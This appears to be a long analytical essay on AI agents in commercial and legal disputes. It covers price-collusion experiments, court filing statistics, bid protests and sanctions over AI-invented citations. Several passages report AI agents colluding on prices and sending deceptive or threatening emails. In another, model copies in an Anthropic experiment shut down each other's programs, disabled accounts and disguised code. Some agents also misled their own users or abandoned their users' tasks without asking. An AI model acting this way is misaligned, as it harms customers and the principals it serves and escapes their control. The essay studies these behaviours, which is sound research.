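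Collusion may be less common when agents have a whole business to run. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 simulations in which agents, usually four at a time, ran competing vending machine businesses for a year. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception or collusion. Using an AI classifier and checks against the simulation's records, Li and colleagues found that 12.6% of the 2,583 emails between agents contained a threat, manipulation, attempted price-fixing or a false factual claim. Most of these were false claims. One collusive email proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Li and colleagues counted such proposals even if the recipient refused, so the figures don't measure how much customers lost.

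Li and colleagues found no evidence that more capable models took greater advantage of weaker ones, or that a model's performance predicted how often it sent such emails. This is mildly reassuring about disputes between agents of unequal ability, although competing shopkeepers have fewer reasons to exploit one another than opponents in a lawsuit do.

### Why high prices don't prove collusion

Suppose two contractors' agents both quote $120,000 for jobs that cost $100,000. Each agent may be holding its price because it expects the other to retaliate if it cuts its price. But each may also be adding 20% to its costs, or wrongly believe that a lower quote would not win more work. The client would see the same bids in all three cases, and could tell them apart only by seeing how one agent responds when the other cuts its price.

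Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, based a test on that response. They copied a running simulation, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original. Even a seller that cares only about current profit would lower its price by about 30–45% of the cut, so they counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than that and the cut brought the first agent no clear gain.

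Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched only 37% of it. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Many of the other models seemed to anchor on particular numbers. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which should make no difference to a strategic seller, the models' relative prices changed in six of seven tests.

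Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two artificial rivals, one that copied the model's last price and one that repeatedly undercut it. They then had each trained agent compete with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned nearly the same profits, so nobody could have distinguished them by their prices. In the pair trained against the copying rival, neither agent responded to a price cut, so cutting would have been profitable. In the pair trained against the undercutting rival, the agents matched a cut in full and the cut lost money, though this happened in only four of nine training runs.

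The audit weakens some of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues found that their agents' prices tended to follow the rival's previous price, which they regarded as consistent with rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu reproduced this pattern with an agent instructed to consider only the current round, which has no reason to punish its rival. What agents write is also a poor guide to how they act. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. However, Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, and their audit does not refute the effect of inserting sentences into its plans.

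Prices can also be too high without enforcement in financial markets. Winston Wei Dou's study found that trading programs earned excess profits by avoiding aggressive trades. Dou told Fortune that the programs "just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal".

Whether this counts as collusion depends partly on the definition. *More on algorithmic culture*, a post on the blog Language Log, quotes a theoretical result that near-monopoly prices can be stable even when neither seller's strategy contains a threat. High prices harm customers whatever process produced them, as Keppo and colleagues argue, but the remedy still depends on the cause. If the agents keep prices high by retaliating against undercutting, hiding rivals' bids from them should help. If each habitually adds a fixed mark-up, hiding bids would change nothing, but a new bidder could undercut them without retaliation.

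### When bidders share a model

Two bidders running on the same model may behave alike even if neither is responding to the other. For example, Anthropic reports that when 30 agents built a game together, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. It also reports that agents asked to write fiction on any subject repeatedly submitted stories called "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

In a tender, the buyer can pay more when the bidding agents make similar mistakes. Suppose a roof repair should cost $100,000, and each of two agents is equally likely to bid $90,000 or $110,000. If their errors are independent, the lower bid averages $95,000, but if they always make the same error, the lower bid averages $100,000. The buyer then pays $5,000 more on average, even though neither agent's average bid is higher.

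So far the measured effect is much smaller. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, had 20 models bid in simulated auctions and measured how closely their bids moved together after allowing for public information about each item. The correlation was 0.053 between agents on the same model and almost zero between agents on different models. In the roof example, a correlation of 0.053 would cost the buyer about $265. An effect of this size could matter more to a public body that buys thousands of services a year. Agents that also share instructions and data may be more alike than those in the experiment. Xu and colleagues also show that auditing bidders one at a time can miss coordination.

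### Opposing representatives who meet again

Repeated dealings can also help the parties to a dispute by giving them a reason to cooperate. If both sides hand over relevant documents promptly, both save money, but each would do better still if the other side did so and it did not. A contractor and a client with a single dispute have no future dealings to protect, so they lack this incentive to cooperate. Their lawyers may have it, however, because they may face each other in dozens of cases.

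In *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), the legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued that clients can benefit from hiring a lawyer known for cooperating, because the choice signals to the other side that they intend to cooperate too. The signal is credible if the lawyer's reputation is worth more to the lawyer than any one client would pay to have them betray it. They thought this was most likely to work in specialties where the same lawyers keep meeting, such as family law. They also recognised that lawyers have their own interests, since those who bill by the hour can earn more from a longer fight.

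It is unclear how well the argument about lawyers' reputations applies to AI representatives. A lawyer may spend decades building a reputation and lose income if it is damaged, but a language model has no income to lose. The model's provider has a reputation, and anyone can test how a commercial model usually behaves, but the party using the model can change its instructions in private. For example, a contractor might know that its client's agent runs on a cooperative model without knowing that the client has told the agent to withhold documents. The contractor can therefore infer less from the name of the model than from the name of a lawyer, unless the client can prove what instructions it gave.

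Both sides may also rent the same model, although conflict-of-interest rules would normally prevent one law firm from representing them both. The two copies could then harm a principal without cooperating. Suppose the contractor's $100,000 roof claim has a 50% chance of success, but the model estimates 40%. The contractor's agent then puts the value of a trial at $20,000 after costs, and the client's agent expects a trial to cost $60,000. If they split the difference, they settle for $40,000 instead of $50,000. Both agents bargained properly, and comparing their estimates would not reveal the error because both made it. A model that undervalued one type of claim could repeat this error in thousands of settlements.

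Two copies might also overlook the same argument, in which case the judge would never hear it. The economic case for opposing advocates depends on each side raising what the other leaves out, which is less likely if both tend to miss the same things. But a shared model that estimated the odds accurately would help the parties settle.

Direct tests of these possibilities are very rare. None of the experiments on bargaining, debate, legal argument or pricing tested whether two AI representatives with separate principals go easy on each other over a long series of disputes. It is therefore unknown how often this happens, or whether copies of one model do it more than different models.

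The indirect evidence on whether rival agents would collude is mixed. Pan and colleagues found that negotiating agents misled or pressured their own user in about one game in seven, so agents are not always loyal to the side they represent. Liang and Xu found that agents pulled outcomes towards an even split, which would look like going easy on the opponent when one side deserved more. But when Anthropic had copies of one model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which reduced everyone's reward.

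### Agents that escalate

Rival agents can also fight when their principals would prefer them to stop. In the vending machine simulations, an agent that had received a deceptive or otherwise hostile email was more likely to reply in kind. Li and colleagues estimate that the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would turn a 12.6% chance into about 19%. This is an association, so it doesn't prove that the first email caused the second.

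Anthropic tested a more severe conflict. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. At first, none of them knew the others existed. The researchers let them work for up to four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models.

All the models soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own code as a competitor's. Nobody had asked for this, and each instruction was reasonable by itself. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If the three tasks had come from three companies, each company could have checked its own instructions without finding the problem.

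Some runs ended when one agent locked out the others, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce. Others were never resolved. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved, while 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. However, Mythos models often locked out their competitors before negotiating, so greater capability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

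An agent in a lawsuit could do less harm than the copies in the experiment, which had enough control over the shared computer to damage each other's work. A client's agent can't delete the contractor's brief, and a judge can intervene. The copies' tendency to assume bad faith is more relevant to lawsuits. If a technical fault makes the contractor send its documents late, the client's agent might treat the delay as obstruction and ask the court for a penalty. The contractor's agent could respond with a motion, and both principals would then be paying for a dispute that a phone call could have resolved.

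Agents that agree to a truce can also fail the people they represent. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to decide which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them. Similarly, a contractor's agent might agree to let an engineer's measurements decide the roof claim, then drop the claim when the measurements went against the contractor. That could be a sensible way to avoid a trial, but the agent would have given up $100,000 without asking the contractor.

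## What court, bid protest and insurance records show

Experiments don't show how much AI has changed ordinary disputes, in which nobody assigns the models and people can decide not to sue. If AI makes argument cheaper for both sides, the contest model predicts more activity in each case but much the same results. The settlement model predicts fewer settlements if trials become cheaper overall. American federal courts publish enough data to partly test these predictions. Protests over federal contracts are a useful comparison because filings there have fallen.

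### A rise in self-represented plaintiffs

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For most of that time, about 11% of cases each year involved a self-represented litigant. The share was 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. There were an average of 23,210 such cases a year up to 2022, and 41,490 in 2025.

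Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined about 2.8 million filings since fiscal 2008 and counted only self-represented plaintiffs. Their share rose from 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.94% afterwards, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The two papers rely largely on the same court database, so their agreement is stronger evidence for the counts than for any explanation of the rise.

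Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs, which had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, began to grow by about 3 points a year after ChatGPT's release. There was no statistically significant jump at the release itself. People gradually taking up a new tool would produce that pattern, but so could a slow economic or political change.

Curl and colleagues cited an estimate that AI would increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Self-represented cases have grown about 1.8-fold, but total civil filings in 2025 were only 14% above their earlier average. There is also no clear evidence that people are dismissing their lawyers. Shah and Levy's totals imply that cases with lawyers were about 7% above their earlier average in 2025, while Cohen-Sasson, comparing average quarters before and after ChatGPT, found that such cases fell 3%.

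Nearly all the growth in self-representation comes from plaintiffs. According to Shah and Levy, cases in which only the plaintiff was self-represented roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from 4,650 to 3,896. In theory, some of the largest gains from cheap representation would go to people who now lose debt suits because they never respond. Federal records show no sign of this, but they are weak evidence because state and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil litigation.

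The growth also varies by type of case. Cohen-Sasson reports that the self-represented share rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases and from 11% to 20% in the mixed category "other statutory", but hardly changed in intellectual property. Shah and Levy split case types into two halves by how common self-representation was before AI. Almost all the increase was in the half where it was already more common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. Many of these cases begin with a factual story that fits a standard form. Patent and securities cases need expert evidence and months of procedural work, which a chatbot does less to replace.

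The new plaintiffs don't seem to be especially poor. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. For at least one of them, the obstacle was finding a willing lawyer. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google who wanted to sue four universities for rejecting his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none would take the cases, so he drafted the complaints with AI. He has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them.

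### Two ways to detect AI-written complaints

Filing counts can't show who used AI, so both papers also examined complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Shah and Levy randomly selected 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram gave any probability above zero that it contained AI-generated text.

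Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022, 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for early 2026 could plausibly be between 13% and 24%.

The 18% covers complaints by both lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs, so it is not an estimate of how many self-represented plaintiffs use AI. They are also underrepresented in the sample, which comes from a public archive to which mainly lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents. If self-represented plaintiffs use AI more than lawyers do, the share across all federal complaints is probably higher than 18%.

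Cohen-Sasson looked only at self-represented plaintiffs, in 12,842 civil rights and "other statutory" complaints, and built a measure that anyone can inspect. It combines three features common in AI-written prose:

- sentences of more uniform length
- frequent use of words that language models favour
- a more varied vocabulary

Cohen-Sasson ranks each complaint on each feature and flags it if its average rank is above the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT are flagged too, so the main result is the increase in the flagged share over the earlier rate. The share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints in the plaintiff's own format and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for free writing. The first figure is 15.4 points with a looser threshold and 10.3 points with a stricter one.

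The measure tracks trends better than it identifies individual AI users. Judging by the group sizes in Cohen-Sasson's comparison of outcomes, about 17.5% of recent free-format complaints are flagged, so perhaps one in five of those would have been flagged even if the plaintiff hadn't used AI. The unflagged group must also include plaintiffs who used AI for research or rewrote a draft it produced. Both errors would tend to hide differences between people who used AI and people who didn't.

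Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to relying on Pangram, a proprietary system whose published benchmark did not include legal documents. It also cites evidence that detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. The 800 older complaints weaken the first objection, because they tested Pangram on legal text and produced one false alarm. Unless many more second-language writers began filing after 2022, false alarms can't explain the rise. Missed AI text would make the true share higher than 18%. The response also wrongly describes the 1,600 complaints as filings by self-represented litigants.

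### Did AI cause the increase?

Even a perfect detector could not show whether plaintiffs who used AI would have stayed out of court without it. Americans all gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so researchers have no comparable group without it. Shah and Levy say they do not identify a causal effect, although they still call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that no study had established whether AI was driving litigation that would not otherwise have reached a court.

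Georgetown Law offers two other explanations, the first of which is economic hardship. People in financial trouble get sued and can't afford lawyers. By the end of 2025, US household debt had reached $18.8 trillion, and more borrowers were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. Self-represented federal filings also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, without AI. The response calculates a 42% increase in four years, while Tashea cites nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013.

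Financial hardship doesn't explain the details of the recent increase very well. If more people were being sued over debts, the number of self-represented defendants should have risen, but it fell. If more of the plaintiffs were poor, the share with fee waivers should also have risen. Hardship could still explain some of the growth in suits that borrowers bring against lenders.

The second explanation is political and harder to dismiss. In 2025 the federal government cut back enforcement that had protected consumers and victims of discrimination. Georgetown Law notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or reversed 42 enforcement actions by October, and that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. People who can no longer rely on an agency to sue for them may sue for themselves, in the same areas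 where filings grew. The largest annual increase in self-represented filings also came in 2025, but they had already risen well above their usual level in fiscal 2024, before the cutbacks.

Local causes are less likely to explain the increase, because Shah and Levy found that self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual total from before AI in all but six states. A change in the mix of cases explains part of it. The odds of a plaintiff being self-represented rose by a factor of about 1.6 based on Cohen-Sasson's raw shares, but by a factor of 1.36 after adjusting for district and type of case.

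AI probably contributed to the remaining increase in filings, given that increase's timing, spread across the country and concentration in document-heavy cases, but nobody yet knows how much. Asking new plaintiffs whether they would have sued without AI would help more in estimating its contribution than another year of filing counts.

### Busier cases, similar results

Cheaper access to court leads to more plaintiffs, while an arms race between the parties would lead to more motions, replies and requests within each case. Shah and Levy looked for such an increase in 46 million docket entries, which are the events recorded in a court's official log of a case, such as motions, responses, orders and scheduling notices.

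Recent cases are hard to compare with old ones because many haven't finished. Counting only finished cases would make 2025 look like a year of unusually quick and simple disputes. Shah and Levy therefore compared the first 180 days of each case and included only cases at least 180 days old. The latest docket figures in the table are for cases filed in the second quarter of 2025, and the latest outcome figures are averages for the period since AI tools became widespread.

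| Federal civil cases, first 180 days | Before AI | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Docket entries per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |
| Self-represented cases that ended: dismissed by the judge | 60% | 63% |
| Self-represented cases that ended: settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented cases that ended: other loss for the self-represented side | 19% | 13% |
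| Self-represented cases that ended: win for the self-represented side | under 1% | under 1% |

Entries per self-represented case rose by 38%. There were also many more such cases, so their total entries in each court rose by 158%. Cases took no longer to finish than before the pandemic, so courts seem to have absorbed the extra work so far. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, which limits how long courts can keep doing so.

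Shah and Levy describe the increase as symmetric, with both sides generating more activity, and warn of an arms race between litigants. Their figures don't establish this, because they compare cases that have a self-represented party with cases that don't, not the two sides of one case. The 23% increase in cases where both sides have lawyers can't be a reaction to a self-represented opponent. It could mean that lawyers on both sides are using AI to file more, which would be closer to the arms race in the contest model, but the paper doesn't separate the two sides' filings.

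Docket entries are also a crude measure of effort. One extra motion can add four entries (the motion, a response, a reply and an order), while a brief that grows from 20 pages to 100 still counts as one. Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota complained about long filings when he dismissed a suit by a self-represented plaintiff, writing that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court".

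The extra activity has not changed results much. Dismissals and other losses together fell from 79% of finished cases to 76%, and settlements rose by the same amount. Georgetown Law sees this as a possible improvement that deserves more attention than the burden on courts. It could be an improvement, because plaintiffs often get some money from a settlement. But the figures cover only cases that ended within 180 days, and the mix of cases has changed since the earlier period.

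Cohen-Sasson's comparison of individual complaints is less encouraging. Flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in unflagged ones. Yet among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% compared with 39.0%). In cases that reached a judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the time with flagged complaints and 8.4% with unflagged ones, but that difference means little because the first figure represents only three wins out of 47.

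The gap in dismissals may partly reflect the age of the cases. AI-style complaints became more common each quarter, so flagged cases tend to be newer. A 2025 case that has already finished is more likely to have ended in an early dismissal than a finished 2023 case, which had more time to settle or reach judgment. Cohen-Sasson recognises that unfinished cases could distort the comparison. Applying Shah and Levy's 180-day method to the same cases would show how much of the gap remains.

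If the gap is real, AI did not necessarily make anyone's case worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that drafting a complaint used to discourage people with weak claims, and that a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may encourage them. Flagged complaints came more often from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample (79.4% compared with 70.2%), which is consistent with AI bringing in newcomers. A second possibility is that models add citations easily but are worse at setting out the specific facts a federal complaint needs.

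AI may sometimes damage a good claim. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes she wrote with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer. This is one opponent's impression, but the extra pages may have lost her the case, whereas in the contest model extra pages can only help the side that files them.

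The two papers' findings on outcomes are compatible. If about one recent complaint in six is flagged and judges dismiss flagged complaints 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only a little over one point, which would be easy to miss in Shah and Levy's totals. More people may also win even if the dismissal rate stays the same, because more people sue.

Shah and Levy worry most about government agencies, which can't quickly hire more lawyers when AI makes it cheaper to sue them. They name civil rights, immigration and benefits appeals as areas with large increases. Cohen-Sasson's figures fit poorly with two of these, since the self-represented share fell by 3.7 percentage points in immigration cases and 2.3 points in Social Security cases. Agencies may still be receiving more suits, because the number of self-represented cases can rise while their share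 falls if cases with lawyers grow faster.

### Why bid protests fell

A company that bids unsuccessfully for a US government contract can challenge the award at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews how the agency ran the competition. The GAO received 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025, 6% fewer than the year before (GAO, 2025). Some companies have already filed protests written with AI, including ones that cite invented decisions. If cheap drafting were enough to produce more disputes, bid protests should have increased too.

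| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Protests GAO upheld, as a share of those it decided on the merits | Protests that GAO upheld or that led the agency to take corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 14% | 52% |

Bid protest filings rose by 22% in fiscal 2023, the year ChatGPT appeared, but AI probably doesn't explain the increase. The number of upheld protests also tripled that year, from 59 to 188, and both figures then fell. AI-drafted complaints would not normally make protests more successful for only one year. Washington Technology's *Bid protests hit decade-low and undermine calls for ‘loser pays’ reforms* (2025) reports that filings have fallen by 40% since 2016.

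The decline does not rule out an effect from AI, because other things changed at the same time. Covington's *GAO’s Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) attributes the 2025 fall mainly to an overhaul of federal purchasing early that year, which greatly reduced the number of contracts awarded. Fewer awards mean fewer losing bidders who could protest. The number of protests per award would be a better test, and it may have risen.

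Some bid protests may also have moved from GAO to the US Court of Federal Claims, the other main forum. SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* notes that protests at the court increased as those at GAO fell, and Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* mentions anecdotal reports of companies going to the court first. SmallGovCon adds that fewer small businesses now compete for federal work and that agencies have merged many smaller contracts into larger ones.

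Better information may have prevented some protests. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2018 lets losing bidders for defence contracts question the Defense Department about its decision, and requires the department to answer. Washington Technology reports that defence contracts fell from 50.5% of protests in fiscal 2018 to 44.2% in 2024. This fits the settlement model, in which a bidder who learns that it lost for a sound reason lowers its estimate of its chance of winning and has less reason to protest. The shift began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be responsible for all of it.

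The rules also make drafting a smaller part of the work and expense of a bid protest than of a civil rights suit. Anyone with a grievance can try to sue in federal court for a $405 fee, which a judge can waive. Only a company with a direct stake in the contract can protest an award, so it must normally have prepared a serious bid, and it has only days to file. Much of the evidence, including the winner's proposal, is confidential, and GAO generally releases it only to lawyers who accept a protective order. A company with a chatbot and no lawyer therefore usually has to argue without seeing the most useful documents.

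Higher fees could further restrain AI-written filings, and "loser pays" proposals would make an unsuccessful protester cover some of the government's costs. Such a rule would deter weak protests, but it would also deter sound ones by small companies that can't risk the bill. Many protests appear to have substance, since GAO upholds the challenge or the agency takes corrective action in about half of them. The falling number of protests also weakens the case for a new penalty.

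Protest numbers for fiscal 2026 will be difficult to compare with those for earlier years. GAO stopped its protest work for 43 days from 1 October 2025 because Congress had not approved its funding, and it extended the deadlines in the 249 cases then under way. Other parts of the government closed for several weeks between January and April 2026, which probably delayed some contract awards. These interruptions could easily account for a rise or fall in protests that year.

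### Both sides of a health insurance claim

Health insurance is a more natural setting for an arms race than bid protests, because the same insurers and hospitals dispute thousands of similar claims. If an insurer refuses to pay, the hospital or the patient can appeal. Insurers can use AI to check claims, and hospitals can use it to document claims and draft appeals.

Suppose an insurer refuses 100 of a hospital's claims, each worth $400. An appeal costs $250 in staff time and succeeds half the time, so it brings in $200 on average and isn't worth making. If AI cuts the cost of an appeal to $20, the hospital should appeal all 100, spending $2,000 to recover about $20,000. At this point AI has corrected mistakes that were previously too expensive to challenge.

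The insurer now has 100 appeals to answer and can respond with its own software. It might approve sound claims sooner, which would save both sides money. Or it might ask for more records with each claim, which the hospital's system would then supply. After several rounds, both sides could be paying for software and staff while the same claims get paid as before. Small providers would be at a disadvantage because much of the cost is fixed. A $100,000 system costs $1 per claim for a hospital with 100,000 claims a year, but $50 per claim for a practice with 2,000.

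These numbers are only illustrative, and the prediction is harder to check than in court because most claims and appeals stay in private files. A useful test would need refusal, appeal and success rates, along with administrative costs, from before and after each side adopted AI. Insurers and hospitals hold most of that information, but insurers benefit from figures that show faster approvals, and hospitals from figures that show more wrongful refusals. Refusals could also rise because billing got worse, and successful appeals could rise because the appeals got better, so neither increase would be enough to tell which side is right.

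### The missing half of each dispute

The federal court records broadly fit the contest model, but at least two other explanations fit equally well. Judges may pay little attention to the additional pages, which corresponds to a low α. Or AI may have improved self-represented plaintiffs' filings while also bringing in weaker claims, so that the two effects cancel out in the averages. The model also predicts that total spending should hardly change, but dockets don't record spending.

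The records don't support the prediction that cheaper trials lead to fewer settlements, since the share of self-represented cases that settled rose slightly. This is a weak test, because disputes that go to trial rarely finish in 180 days. Trials also may not have become cheaper, if the parties spend their savings on more motions. The rise in filings fits the simpler idea that more people sue when suing costs less. But bid protests suggest that cheaper drafting brings in new disputes only where drafting was the main obstacle.

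Almost none of this evidence shows AI on both sides of the same case. Both court studies tested plaintiffs' complaints for AI use but not defendants' replies. A study could run a detector on each side's opening filings, then compare docket activity and outcomes in cases where neither, one or both sides appear to have used AI. The comparison would be imperfect because AI drafts that lawyers have edited are harder to detect, and people with weaker cases may rely on AI more. But unlike a count of filings or docket entries, it would distinguish growth caused by both sides using AI against each other from growth caused by more people suing.

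## Case reports from procurement, arbitration and the courts

Individual cases can show who used AI, whether anyone checked its work, and what followed, all of which the court statistics leave out. They are a skewed sample because AI use in a dispute usually becomes public only when it goes wrong, so lawyers who check the AI's work rarely appear in them.

### Invented cases on both sides

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, for breach of contract over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a Mississippi lawyer whose signature also appeared on them and who was responsible to the court for how the case was run.

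In November 2025 the city asked the court to decide the case in its favour without a trial, and Withers filed a brief opposing the request. The city also disputed some fees that the court had ordered its lawyers to pay. When Judge Sharion Aycock read the briefs, she couldn't find six of the court decisions they cited, four in the city's briefs and two in Withers's. Her *Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2025) required the lawyers to bring copies of all six to a hearing and explain why she should not penalise them. Both sides then admitted that the citations came from AI and that nobody had verified them.

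The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026) describes a case in which each side had two lawyers nominally supervising its AI, but none of the four checked the AI's citations. Kathleen Wilson, who represented Withers, used a program called First Drafts to write her brief. Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, put results from AI research software into briefs she drafted, although her firm's policy required lawyers to verify what the software produced. She first told the judge that the software covered the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi, and then said that it did cover Mississippi. The two local lawyers didn't know that their colleagues had used AI, and neither had reviewed the briefs.

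In the case covered by 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI*, the lawyers used AI only for research and drafting. Rob Freund, a lawyer quoted in the article, suggested that the clients had been "paying for ChatGPT (or whatever LLM) to argue against itself". That goes a little too far, because the two sides used different products and the court's order doesn't identify the models behind them.

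The judge raised the problem of invented cases on her own initiative, five weeks after the city's first motion. The city's brief had cited one invented case, and Wilson's answer cited two more. All four lawyers learned from the judge's order that their own filings contained invented cases. An opponent ought to be good at catching this kind of error, because anyone can look up a case and an invented one embarrasses whoever cited it. The order doesn't record whether either side had checked the other's citations.

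The simplest explanation is that lawyers who don't look up their own citations don't look up their opponent's either. Another possibility is that the invented citations supported sound rules. Williams maintained in her defence that her briefs had stated the law correctly, even though the cases she cited for it did not exist. If she was right, Withers's lawyers had little reason to dispute those passages, because an opponent looks for statements that are both wrong and damaging.

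The debate theory assumes that each side searches for flaws in what the other says. Neither lawyer seems to have used her software for that, so the case doesn't refute the theory. A program that looked up every citation in the other side's brief would probably have found the invented cases, since that is how the judge found them.

But the case shows how AI can weaken both safeguards at once. Suppose each side fails to check 20% of citations. If the two sides' lapses are independent, 4% of invented citations get past both. If both sides skip the same checks because they trust similar tools, up to 20% do.

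Judge Aycock could not decide the city's motion on briefs that cited invented cases. After the hearing in January 2026, she halted the case and cancelled the trial set for March. In June she removed all four lawyers. She ordered Wilson to pay $2,500, Williams $3,500, and the local lawyers $1,000 each, and barred Wilson and Williams from appearing before the court for two years.

The clients probably lost more than the $8,000 their lawyers paid in fines. Mississippi Free Press (2026) notes that the judge accused neither client of wrongdoing, but both lost their trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers, who would need time to learn the case. The court could also dismiss Withers's claim unless he found a lawyer by 7 August or told the court that he would represent himself. The lawyers on both sides wasted most of a year by doing very little work, whereas in the contest model the waste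 from an arms race consists of extra work on each side.

Withers's local lawyer, Shauncey Ridgeway, later checked every citation his side had submitted in that court and found more errors, including an invented quotation. Two months after apologising to Judge Aycock, Wilson filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and that court sanctioned her too.

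### An arbitration award with invented authorities

In a Canadian arbitration, the arbitrator cited invented cases, and the losing side checked the citations. Reports of the case don't mention AI use by either party.

According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, a clinic claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public healthcare institution in Quebec for services provided between 2019 and 2022. The arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the clinic had missed a time limit. In November the claimants asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, arguing that an AI system had invented its legal sources. The court agreed and annulled the award in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning, and says every legal citation in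 the award was invented. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the judge gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

The claimants had a much stronger reason to check citations than the lawyers in Mississippi did. They had just lost a claim for 1.2 million dollars, and exposing the arbitrator's invented cases could win them a new hearing, not just weaken one argument, which may be all that a lawyer gains by finding an invented case in an opponent's brief. Still, it took more than eight months from the award to get a new hearing, and the arbitration then had to start again.

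The new hearing may not change the result. The claimants had also argued that the contract's 90-day deadline for giving notice of a claim was unlawful, but the court found it valid, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. The first arbitrator may therefore have reached a defensible result while relying on cases that did not exist, and the second could dismiss the claim again. This resembles Williams's defence that her invented cases supported correct statements of law, and neither court accepted that as an excuse. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the Quebec court stressed the importance of written reasons to trust in a decision. A losing party can't judge whether it lost fairly if the cases cited against it are fictitious.

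The court did not forbid arbitrators from using AI. Taylor Wessing writes that an award may stand if AI played only a minimal or secondary role. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* likewise says that the use of AI was not in itself the reason for annulment.

Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would know that an arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI if there were no invented citations. An arbitrator could let a model decide the case, then look up each citation before signing. That arbitrator would have delegated just as much as the one in Quebec, but the losing party would have no evidence to show a court. As models invent fewer cases, evidence from false citations will become rarer, even if arbitrators delegate more.

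### From submission to award with the AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator avoids the problem of concealment, because both parties know about the AI and agree to it. The association's page *AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure. In the roof dispute, it would work as follows:

1. The contractor and the client each submit a position statement, their evidence and the legal authorities they rely on.
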